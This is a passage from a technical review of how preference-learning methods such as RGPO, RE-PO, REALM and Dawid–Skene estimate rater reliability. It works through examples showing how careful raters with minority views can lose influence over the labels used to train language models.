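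RGPO's largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1, and RGPO raised it to only 26.1. Half of the HelpSteer2 scores in the table are still lower with RGPO than before any preference training, so in those cases it would have been better not to train on this data.

### Where RGPO's gains come from

Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using DPO on Llama and MultiPref.

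| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Loss weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came from the inferred labels. The loss weights had almost no effect by themselves but added about a point when combined with the inferred labels.

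The inferred labels change which comparisons the model is trained on as well as which output wins. Compared with equal votes, Dawid–Skene raises the share of ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. A comparison can have the latent label "tie" even if nobody answered "tie", because a split between A and B may be more probable under that label than under either of the others. After dropping ties, RGPO trains on 7,424 MultiPref comparisons, compared with 9,177 for ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO also cuts training time per epoch by 19%, which the smaller dataset alone would explain.

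Some of RGPO's benefit may therefore come from dropping disputed comparisons, which wouldn't require reliability estimates. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter, removing the 4% of labels that raters had marked as unconfident or random guesses. The Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7 to 45.2, about half of RGPO's gain, while the length-controlled score rose only from 35.6 to 36.1. A more direct test would drop the comparisons with the closest votes, in the same number as RGPO drops, but they don't report one.

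RGPO keeps some comparisons on which raters split evenly. In one example, four raters split 2–2 over two answers about keeping food warm. Equal voting would have produced a tie and no training example. RGPO labeled A as better and trained on the comparison, so the label depended on which raters chose each answer.

The experiments with λ suggest that strong discounts for disagreement don't help. Using s itself as the weight, which nearly removes 3–2 votes, gave a length-controlled score of 35.5, the same as plain DPO. The best score, 39.1, came from λ = 3, the largest value tried, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66. Arena-Hard was highest at λ = 1, but its scores varied irregularly as λ increased (44.4, 46.6, 44.3, 46.2, 45.3, 45.2), so differences of a point or two may be noise. All six scores beat plain DPO.

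### Who the reliability estimates describe

Some MultiPref raters had reliability estimates below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of them had labelled very few comparisons, so their low scores reflect a lack of data. RGPO's updates have no prior to correct for this.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the method doesn't unfairly penalize raters who were given many ambiguous comparisons. The tie label should help, but the model has no measure of how close a pair is, so it could still underrate careful raters who were given difficult pairs, as in the earlier example of the two teams.

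On HelpSteer2, the "raters" were positions in the list of labels, and their estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Huang and colleagues take this spread, along with differences in how the positions scored outputs, as evidence that positions capture something systematic. The positions likely differ because of the samples they cover, not the care of the raters. Only disputed samples got a fourth and fifth rater, so if the list follows the order of collection, the later positions come mostly from those samples. RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 probably come from the dropped ties and the margin of each vote, since they can't come from knowing which people were careful.

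### RE-PO: the language model as another voter

*RE-PO* (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates rater reliability while the language model trains. It assumes that each label is either correct or reversed. Let p be the language model's current probability that the chosen output is better, calculated from DPO's implied rewards. Let η be the rater's reliability, the probability that their label is correct.

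There are two ways the rater could have given this label. Either the chosen output is better and the label is correct, which has probability pη, or the other output is better and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − η). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The denominator is the flip model's probability for the label, with the language model supplying the scores. Dividing w by 1 − w and taking logarithms gives

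log(w/(1 − w)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(η/(1 − η)).

The last term is the rater's log-odds weight. RE-PO therefore combines the rater's vote with the model's prediction just as the one-coin model combines two raters' votes.

The training loss uses w as a soft label:

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).

To find the effect on the model, write p = σ(z), where z is the difference between the two outputs' rewards. As z increases, log p rises at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p. With w held fixed, the push on z is therefore

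w(1 − p) − (1 − w)p = w − p.

If a rater has η = 1, then w = 1 and the push is 1 − p, as in ordinary DPO. If η = 0.5, then w = p and the label has no effect. Below 0.5, w is smaller than p and the label pushes the model towards the output the rater rejected.

| Model's probability for the chosen output | Push in DPO | Push in RE-PO, η = 0.9 | Push in RE-PO, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
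| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Unlike DPO, RE-PO gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, even from a rater who is right 90% of the time. This protects the model from the rater's occasional mistakes, but if the model is confidently wrong, correct labels will do little to change it.

Cao and colleagues give an example from a task that asked for a single number naming a document's topic. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems, while the rejected response gave the number and a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

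### Estimating each rater's reliability in RE-PO

After calculating w for each label, RE-PO chooses each rater's η to maximize the sum of w log η + (1 − w) log(1 − η) over that rater's labels. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the new η is the average of w over those labels.

Recalculating every average after each training step would be slow, so in practice RE-PO moves η a tenth of the way towards the average in the current batch. If a rater has only one label in each batch where they appear, η would be about as noisy as a plain average of 19 labels, which makes it a rough estimate for any one rater. However, the moving average lets η adapt as the language model improves.

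Theorem 4.1 in the paper gives conditions under which repeated full updates converge to the rater's true reliability, η, from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. There must be unlimited data, and the language model must be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true preference probabilities. These probabilities must also not all be 50%.

The proof uses the average log-likelihood of the rater's labels as a function of η, which is strictly concave and so has a single peak. The function's slope is (T(η) − η)/(η(1 − η)), where T(η) is the updated value, so the updates can stop only at the peak. The true reliability is a stopping point because averaging the correct probabilities that each label is right gives the share of labels that are right. If the model gave every comparison 50%, the probability w that a label is right would always equal η, and the estimate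 would never move.

Calibration is a strong assumption, because a calibrated model already predicts the preferences that training is supposed to teach it. Suppose instead that the model is almost certain about every comparison, whether or not it is right. Then w is close to 1 when the rater agrees with the model and close to 0 otherwise, so η just measures how often they agree. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look trustworthy. They started from models already trained to follow instructions.

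The RE-PO paper also tested its reliability estimates on a small language model, treating GPT-4o's preferences as the truth and adding known amounts of noise to the labels. The estimates closely followed the true reliability, both for one simulated rater and for two with different error rates. These errors were artificial, so the test doesn't cover a group of people who share a preference that the model lacks.

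### RE-PO's results

Cao and colleagues trained two models on MultiPref with a separate η for each rater. RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%. With another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, as the judge, Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 36.3% to 40.4% and Mistral-7B's from 30.2% to 32.9%.

Most raters had an η close to 1 in RE-PO, with a tail of lower values. RGPO's average of 0.646 for the same dataset isn't directly comparable, because RGPO doesn't allow reliable raters to disagree about close pairs, as RE-PO and the flip model do. RGPO's average also includes accuracy on ties.

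RE-PO's largest improvement was 7.0 points, both in Mistral's length-controlled score with DPO (from 28.5% to 35.5%) and in Llama's raw score with IPO (from 41.6% to 48.6%). Neither result used MultiPref. The training data had no rater identifiers, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one virtual rater. Because every label then had the same η, the gains must have come from discounting labels that contradicted the language model, not from weighting raters differently.

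The same effect could account for much of the gain on MultiPref. Retraining on MultiPref with a single η shared by all raters would test this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The 7.0-point gain for Mistral also depends on the settings. It came from the best of eight combinations of the starting η and the update speed, measured on the same benchmark. The other seven beat DPO by 1.6 to 4.9 points. Simple label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, had a higher length-controlled score than RE-PO in two of the eight pairings of model and training method.

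### REALM: two answer options make reliability harder to learn

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use a similar idea for classification, where raters choose from a fixed list of K options. They assume that a rater answers as the language model would with probability β and otherwise guesses:

P(rater answers y) = βP(model answers y) + (1 − β)/K.

Training adjusts the model and every rater's β together. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on real crowd labels that could be checked against trusted answers, so no language model had to judge the results. For each task they selected equal numbers of the best and worst raters, so the pools are more varied than an ordinary crowd. The table shows the accuracy of Flan-T5-base, a small language model, after training on all the labels.

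| Task | Options | Labels pooled | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene labels | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 2 | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews | 2 | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions | 7 | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

As expected, REALM gained nothing on the emotion task, which served as a control because its raters were trained and similarly good. With only one label kept per item, Dawid–Skene could not be used, but REALM still reached 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training.

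A pretrained model can also help to choose the right one of two mirrored solutions. In a simulation with two options, one rater was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. Training on Dawid–Skene labels gave an accuracy of 35.1%, and REALM gave 64.8%, almost exactly the mirror image. The Dawid–Skene labels had matched the two bad raters. REALM presumably avoided this because the language model already leaned towards the right answers.

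Ghiasvand and colleagues then checked whether β recovers raters' true accuracy. For raters who were right 90% of the time, β was between 0.81 and 0.99 on tasks with three or more options, but only between 0.28 and 0.44 on the two-option task. The ranking of the raters was correct in every case.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of β. Guesses are sometimes right, so a rater's accuracy is β + (1 − β)/K, where K is the number of options. An accuracy of 0.9 corresponds to a β of 0.87 with four options and 0.8 with two. With two options, an accuracy of 0.5 corresponds to a β of zero, and REALM's estimate of 0.01 for such a rater is about right. Its estimates for the rater with 0.9 accuracy are still much too low.

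Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that raters who follow the model are harder to distinguish from raters who guess when there are only two options. Even if the model is certain of its answer, a rater who follows it is only twice as likely to agree with it as one who guesses. With five options, the follower is five times as likely to agree. A rater's β can also trade off against the model's confidence. If the model gives an answer 75% and β is 0.8, the formula gives a 70% chance that the rater will choose that answer. The chance is the same if the model gives the answer 100% and β is 0.4. This trade-off exists with more options too, but each agreement then provides more evidence about the rater.

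Pairwise comparisons have two options unless raters can declare a tie, so REALM's difficulty should also apply to them. A method that learns reliability together with the language model may rank raters correctly but misjudge how much their reliability differs, and the log-odds weight depends on the size of that difference.

### Human comparisons with known answers

In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested reliability estimates on real human comparisons with known right answers. Their method, BoRaEM, fits the scaled model with an EM algorithm and doesn't train a language model.

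In one dataset, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and BoRaEM ordered 79.21% correctly. The data collectors had already removed people who failed easy test questions, which probably left little for BoRaEM to correct. In the other dataset, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. Bradley–Terry ordered 68.04% of those pairs correctly, compared with 69.59% for BoRaEM and 70.02% for Crowd-BT.

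The gains were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all raters. Methods that estimate reliability stayed accurate, while ordinary Bradley–Terry became much less accurate. Reliability estimates therefore protect against a bad pool of raters, but they add little if the collectors have already screened people well. Items in these datasets appeared in about 50 comparisons on average, far more than outputs in a typical preference dataset.

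### What language-model judges can measure

Most of the comparisons used to train language models have no trusted answers, so Huang, Cao and their colleagues relied on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. These benchmarks can show whether a language-model judge prefers one training method's answers to another's. RE-PO's advantage also held with a second judge. But the benchmarks don't test the people who labelled the training data.

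Suppose a third of the raters sincerely prefer short answers and the judge prefers detailed ones. Reducing those raters' influence will raise the win rate, just as it would if they had been clicking at random. Length control removes some of this bias, but the same problem arises with tone, format or caution.

An additional problem with RE-PO is that it gives raters less weight when they disagree with the language model being trained. If the judge favors the same kinds of responses as that model, the score may rise even when the raters' choices correctly reflected what they wanted. Using a different language-model judge doesn't rule this out, since both judges may favor similar responses.

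Human raters can also see less improvement than model judges do. To check a different training method, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model's answers to 150 prompts before and after training. A majority of the four language-model judges favoured the trained model on 63% of the pairs, while one of the three human raters favoured it on 51%. The sample is small and the raters weren't experts, so this is only weak evidence of a general gap.

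Neither Huang and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues asked people to compare the trained models' answers or reported how well the models predict labels held back from training. The prediction test would be easy to run on MultiPref because it includes rater identifiers. Developers could set aside some comparisons from each rater, train with and without weights, and measure how often each model agrees with the raters who lost influence through weighting and with those who gained it.

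## What does the estimator do when raters sincerely disagree?

When two groups of equally careful raters want different things, the Dawid–Skene model counts the smaller group's preferences as mistakes. How much influence that group loses depends on how often the two groups disagree.

### Seven raters against three

Suppose ten raters judge every comparison, seven from one group and three from another. The groups prefer different outputs on a share c of the comparisons and the same output on the rest. Each rater accidentally reports the opposite of their own view 10% of the time, so all ten are equally careful.

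Assume that the inferred label always matches the larger group's preference. Raters in that group then match it 90% of the time. Raters in the smaller group also match it 90% of the time on uncontested comparisons, but on contested ones they match it only when they slip, which is 10% of the time. Their estimated accuracy is therefore

p = 0.9(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.9 − 0.8c.

Each rater in the larger group keeps an accuracy of 0.9 and a log-odds weight of 2.20. The table shows what happens to the other three raters.

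| Share of comparisons contested | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight | Smaller group's share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.32 | votes count in reverse |

At c = 0.4, the three raters have a combined weight of 0.97, less than half the weight of one rater in the larger group. The seven raters in the larger group can't split evenly, so their votes always leave a margin of at least 2.20, and the other three can't change any inferred label.

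EM would produce labels close to the ones assumed here. The initial majority vote, with ties broken at random, matches the larger group's preference on about 93% of contested comparisons. The weights calculated from that start raise this to 99.7%. With two groups of five, the assumption would fail because nothing in the votes would favour either group.

A full confusion matrix for each rater doesn't help. If the outputs appear in random order, both diagonal entries of a smaller-group rater's matrix are 0.58. More comparisons would only make that estimate more precise.

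The votes contain evidence of a second group. Two of its members agree 82% of the time, whereas two raters with an accuracy of 0.58 and independent mistakes would agree only 51% of the time. But the model assumes conditional independence, so it has no parameter to represent this agreement.

The effect also depends on the same people dissenting each time. Suppose that 40% of comparisons still split the raters seven to three, but a different three dissent each time. Every rater then has an estimated accuracy of about 0.80, so all the weights are equal even though the raters disagree as much as before.

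### Votes that count in reverse

When more than half of the comparisons are contested, the model treats a vote for output A from a rater in the smaller group as evidence for output B. This helps predict the larger group's preference on contested comparisons. But the model also reverses the rater's votes on uncontested comparisons, where everyone wants the same output and the rater picks it 90% of the time.

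Chhan and colleagues produced a similar split in a simulation. Their method assumes that at least 51% of raters judge by one shared reward, and it calculates each rater's weight from the correlations between raters' votes. Of 15 simulated raters comparing clips of a hopping robot, 11 preferred clips in which it moved forward quickly and four preferred clips in which it jumped high. After 25,000 training steps, a weight of roughly zero separated the two groups.

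After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the groups. The robot had learned both to move forward and to jump, so the clips in which it moved fastest also tended to be the ones in which it jumped highest, and the two groups chose the same clips. The weights changed because the comparisons did, even though the raters' goals stayed the same. A low reliability estimate can therefore reflect which comparisons a developer happened to collect.

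### Majority vote and pooling

A majority vote also favours the larger group, so part of this effect does not come from reliability estimates. The next table shows how much of the training signal supports the larger group's preference under four treatments of the contested comparisons, with c = 0.4 and all ten raters voting on each comparison.

| Treatment | Support for the larger group's preference |
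|---|---|
| Pooling all labels equally | 66% |
| Pooling with log-odds weights | 85% |
| Majority vote | 93% |
| Dawid–Skene labels | 99.7% |

The true share of raters who hold that preference is 70%. Equal pooling gives the closest estimate, and accidental slips account for the remaining gap. Majority vote already removes most of the smaller group's dissent, so Dawid–Skene has little left to remove.

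Majority voting and weighted voting differ more when only a few raters see each comparison, as in real preference data. If a developer picks three of the ten raters at random, two or three of them come from the smaller group 18% of the time. Ignoring slips, a majority vote then produces that group's preferred label on a contested comparison. With the weights from the example, two smaller-group raters have a combined weight of 0.65, less than the third rater's 2.20, so the third rater's label wins. The smaller group's label wins only when all three raters come from that group, which happens less than 1% of the time.

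The weights also make labels on uncontested comparisons less accurate. If a panel has one rater from the larger group and two from the smaller one, and each is right 90% of the time on these comparisons, an unweighted majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. The estimated weights let the rater from the larger group overrule the other two, which raises the error rate to 10%. Raters who disagree with the larger group about tone would similarly lose influence over questions of fact, even though they answer those just as accurately.

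Estimating reliability during training has the same problem. If the language model in RE-PO has learned to predict the larger group's choices with near certainty, a smaller-group rater's η is again 0.58, the rate at which they match those choices.

### What a single reward represents

Equal pooling keeps the smaller group's votes, but the reward model still has to combine them into one score per output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score means. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to mixed preferences ranks outputs by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. The Borda count of an output is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another output:

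BC(a) = average over all outputs b of P(a preferred to b).

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward function that can take any shape. The result follows from setting the slope of the loss to zero. At the best fit, every output a satisfies

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) + λr(a) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

where λ is the strength of a small penalty on large scores. The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of outputs. The left side rises with r(a), so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

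Ranking outputs by majority preference can differ from ranking them by how much people benefit on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 unit to everyone else, who find it annoying. Including it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour the response without it, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

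A comparison records which output someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no method can always rank outputs correctly by their average benefit. They also caution that giving more influence to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

If the differences between raters behave like random errors, independent and with the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions a reward fitted to equally pooled comparisons ranks outputs by average benefit. That ranking is not guaranteed when raters disagree because they want different things.

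Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to DPO. In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries beat each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons, so DPO ranks them first.

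The ranking can also depend on which outputs a developer chooses to compare. In another example, two groups of equal size disagree about outputs 1 and 2, and a third output is rarely included. Raising the third output's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes the output DPO ranks highest from output 2 to output 1. More data wouldn't fix this, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

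With log-odds weights on the pooled labels, the Borda count derivation still holds, but each rater's preferences count in proportion to their weight. In the example with c = 0.4, the smaller group counts for 6% of the average instead of 30%. Shirali and colleagues argue that weighting people unequally needs a strong justification. Here the justification would be that the three raters make more mistakes, which is false.

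Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of mixing criteria in real data. They used a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness half and 25% for one trained on both. The raters followed different instructions, but the reward model would have the same difficulty if their values had differed.

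### How much disagreement is sincere?

The example treats c as known, but in real data a sincere difference and a slip produce the same vote.

Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement to taste. To check their categories of causes, three of them classified 50 new disputed comparisons from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. They estimated that style, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements, though carelessness could have contributed to the same cases.

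Their counts still give a rough range for c. Raters strongly preferred opposite outputs on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Including weaker disagreements raises these figures to the 39% and 24% reported earlier. If the same three raters in ten held the minority view in every disagreement, they would have 22% of the weight at c = 0.11 and about 6% at c = 0.39. In practice, a person in the minority on length may be in the majority on formatting, which would spread the loss of weight more evenly across raters.

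*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares MultiPref's expert and crowd pools. Among 2,885 comparisons with a clear winner in both pools, the pools chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the dataset, switching pools changed the majority label on 23.6% of comparisons. Each pool gave only two labels per comparison, so random errors would cause some of these changes even if experts and crowd workers had the same preferences. Switching pools did not change the ranking of the language models that wrote the answers. The choice of pool matters more for training a reward model, because training uses the label on each individual comparison.

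A more direct test is to give people the same comparison twice, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did with 75 comparisons between personalised answers. Raters chose the same side again 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

If each rater has a stable view and slips independently in each session, repeating a choice 68% of the time implies a 20% slip rate. Different raters agreed with each other 72% of the time in the summary project described earlier. The tasks differ, but people may be no more consistent with themselves than with each other. The 10% slip rate in the example may therefore be too low for open-ended answers. Doubling it hardly changes the outcome, however. At c = 0.4, the smaller group would get about 7% of the weight.

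Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers don't express a preference. They compared pairs of ratings that the same person had given to very similar material on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also classified 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 57% of these cases, and in 32% had made up a view on the spot based on what seemed important at the time.

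Those percentages describe only cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't measure how often people lack a real opinion overall. But the study does make disagreement weaker evidence that people hold different values, because two people may judge a greeting differently when neither has a real opinion about it.

Some individual differences also seem to persist. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a language model predicted people's judgements from examples of their earlier ones. With eight examples from the same person, it correctly predicted 50.1% of harmlessness labels and 52.5% of helpfulness labels. With examples from someone else, it predicted 46.0% and 48.3%. Part of this advantage may come from people's habits in using the scale. On the harmlessness labels where at least two of the three raters agreed, always guessing each person's most common answer worked slightly better than the language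 model.

The studies suggest that preference data contain a lot of noise within each person's judgments and smaller, stable differences between people. Both affect a reliability estimate. None of the studies measures how often the same raters are outvoted, which determines how much weight a group loses.

### Who loses weight?

Few datasets can show whether low-scoring raters are careless, because collectors usually delete the work of people they reject. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found two datasets that had kept this work. In one, 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the collectors had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered 16 survey questions about their working conditions, and 40 were marked as spammers.

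The researchers scored every rater with three methods and removed the lowest scorers. One method was MACE, the model described earlier in which a rater either knows the right answer or responds from habit. The other two were average agreement with other raters and CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items.

On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the safety data, MACE and average agreement did better than keeping everyone only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they worked best when they removed 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters, because the methods often discarded people with unusual opinions.

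Most of the spammers answered much as other raters did, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Agreement-based methods work best against raters who answer at random. A rater who always picks the most popular answer often agrees with others, and can score higher than a careful rater with a minority view.

These results come from ratings and survey answers rather than pairwise comparisons, and the spammer labels depend on the collectors' own checks. The study also removed raters outright, whereas log-odds weights reduce their influence by degrees. But it is the closest test of whether low scores identify careless people, and the low scorers often weren't careless.

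There is less evidence about which social groups lose influence. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) cites an earlier finding by Prabhakaran and colleagues that combining labels can remove the views of demographic minorities. That finding is about aggregation in general, so it would apply to a majority vote too.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. But the inconsistent raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the others. Removing them made the combined judgements stricter and changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

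A high score doesn't guarantee fair judgement either. In *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023) studied predictions of whether defendants would reoffend and ratings of how toxic comments were, both with known answers. Some raters were accurate overall but treated demographic groups differently. Dawid–Skene was not substantially more accurate or fair than a majority vote.

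### Is there a right answer to infer?

*Whose Gold?* criticizes the habit of treating raters as "noisy instruments measuring a single underlying quantity". Whether that is a mistake depends on what the developer asked the raters to do.

Many developers hire raters to apply a written standard, not to express their own taste. If raters must always prefer a correct answer to a friendlier but incorrect one, choosing the friendlier answer is an error, even if the rater sincerely prefers it. The comparison then has a correct latent label, and the three raters in the example should get less weight if they are the ones departing from the standard.

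Clear standards also seem to help in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, reports that reward models improved when clear protocols guided the labelling. When the data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. When language models with human guidance relabelled data that people had already verified, they matched the verified labels on 87% of objective comparisons and 77% of subjective ones.

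But Dawid–Skene doesn't use the written standard. It infers the label from the votes, so it treats the larger group's reading of the instructions as correct. If seven raters misunderstand a rule and three apply it correctly, the three lose weight exactly as in the example. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters can be consistent, but weighting would favour the more common reading. The developer could instead settle the question by rewriting the instructions. Including a few comparisons with trusted answers would at least show whether the larger group is following the standard.

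For open-ended tasks without such a standard, Huang and colleagues offer a different defence. RGPO, their method for DPO, assumes that each comparison has a latent true preference, which they say is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". They describe it as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting labels into a coherent signal.

This interpretation of the label is reasonable, but it doesn't change the example. The calculation of 0.58 uses only how often each rater matches the inferred label, whatever that label means. RGPO then trains the language model to prefer the output labelled as better, just as it would if the label were objectively correct.

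RGPO's loss weights reduce the effect somewhat. In a version with two answers, its reliability estimates equal the accuracies, 0.9 and 0.58, so the smaller group keeps 22% of the total instead of 6%. A contested comparison with a clean 7–3 vote gets a loss weight of 0.62, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one. If all ten raters had the same reliability estimate, the contested comparison's weight would be 0.56. The estimates therefore make RGPO give slightly more weight to contested comparisons, always in the larger group's direction.

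The tie label could help more, because when RGPO drops a contested comparison as a tie, it doesn't train on the larger group's preference. But dropping the comparison also discards the smaller group's preference, and gives that group no more influence over the comparisons that remain.

Huang and colleagues' defence works better if the label means the output that most raters prefer. A developer might reasonably want to train on that, since a single model can't give everyone their favourite answer. In that case, 0.58 correctly measures how well a smaller-group rater predicts the majority's choice. It still doesn't measure how carefully that rater works, and using a single number per rater still discards good votes on uncontested comparisons.

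*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on disagreement, traces it to the material, the task design and the raters, and these can interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may mean different things to different groups. The survey also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. In the example, raters' slips are random and the difference between the groups is systematic, but Dawid–Skene combines both into one error rate.

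## Can sincere disagreement be told apart from error?

A careful rater with a minority view can get the same reliability estimate as a careless one. In the example of seven raters against three, members of the smaller group had an estimated accuracy of 0.58 when the groups disagreed on 40% of comparisons. A rater who makes mistakes on 42% of all comparisons would get the same estimate. But the careful rater agrees with others in the same group and usually gives the same answer when asked again, while the careless one does neither.

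### Patterns of agreement

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) introduced the spectral meta-learner, which estimates every rater's accuracy at once from how their answers vary together. The method starts from the covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for each rater. If the two possible answers are +1 and −1 and each is correct half the time, the entry for raters 1 and 2 is b₁b₂, the correlation from the three-rater formula, where b = 2p − 1 for a rater of accuracy p.

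If all raters respond to one latent label and make independent mistakes, each off-diagonal entry in the covariance matrix of their votes is the product of two numbers, one for each rater. These entries match those of a rank-one matrix whose leading eigenvector lists the raters' numbers, up to a common factor. The method estimates this eigenvector and weights each rater's vote by their entry. The votes don't determine the eigenvector's overall sign, so the method assumes that most raters do better than chance.

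These weights are proportional to b, which approximates the log-odds weight for raters whose accuracy is near 50%. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 counts four times as much as one with 0.6, compared with 5.4 times as much under log-odds weights. Parisi and colleagues warn that the method may do less well when one rater is much better than the rest.

Parisi and colleagues proved that the matrix has rank two when some raters form a cartel whose members all try to match a target of their own. The proof doesn't depend on the members' motives, so it also covers a sincere minority. With seven raters in one group, three in the other, and 40% of comparisons contested, the correlation is 0.64 between raters in the same group and 0.13 between raters in different groups. The leading eigenvector gives each rater in the smaller group a third of the weight of a rater in the larger group. The two groups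 have opposite signs in the second eigenvector, which identifies each rater's group. The second eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern that eigenvector accounts for, is 1.8, compared with 4.6 for the first. If the three raters in the smaller group were careless instead and made independent mistakes, the second eigenvalue would be zero.

The leading eigenvector can't by itself distinguish sincere disagreement from error. When half of the comparisons are contested, it gives the smaller group a weight of zero, the same as a rater who guesses. Parisi and colleagues present this as protection against a cartel, and in their simulations the method still produced nearly perfect labels when a fifth of the voters belonged to one. But if the smaller group is sincere, the zero weight makes the method ignore careful raters.

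### Crowd-PrefRL

Crowd-PrefRL gets its labels from the spectral meta-learner. To test it, Chhan and colleagues simulated 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. In about 90% of the crowds, the inferred labels had a lower error rate than a majority vote, usually by no more than four percentage points. The difference was larger when raters' error rates varied more. In a crowd where the difference was about four points, robots trained on the inferred labels outperformed those trained on majority votes in all three tasks. In a crowd where the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, the two sets of robots had closer scores.

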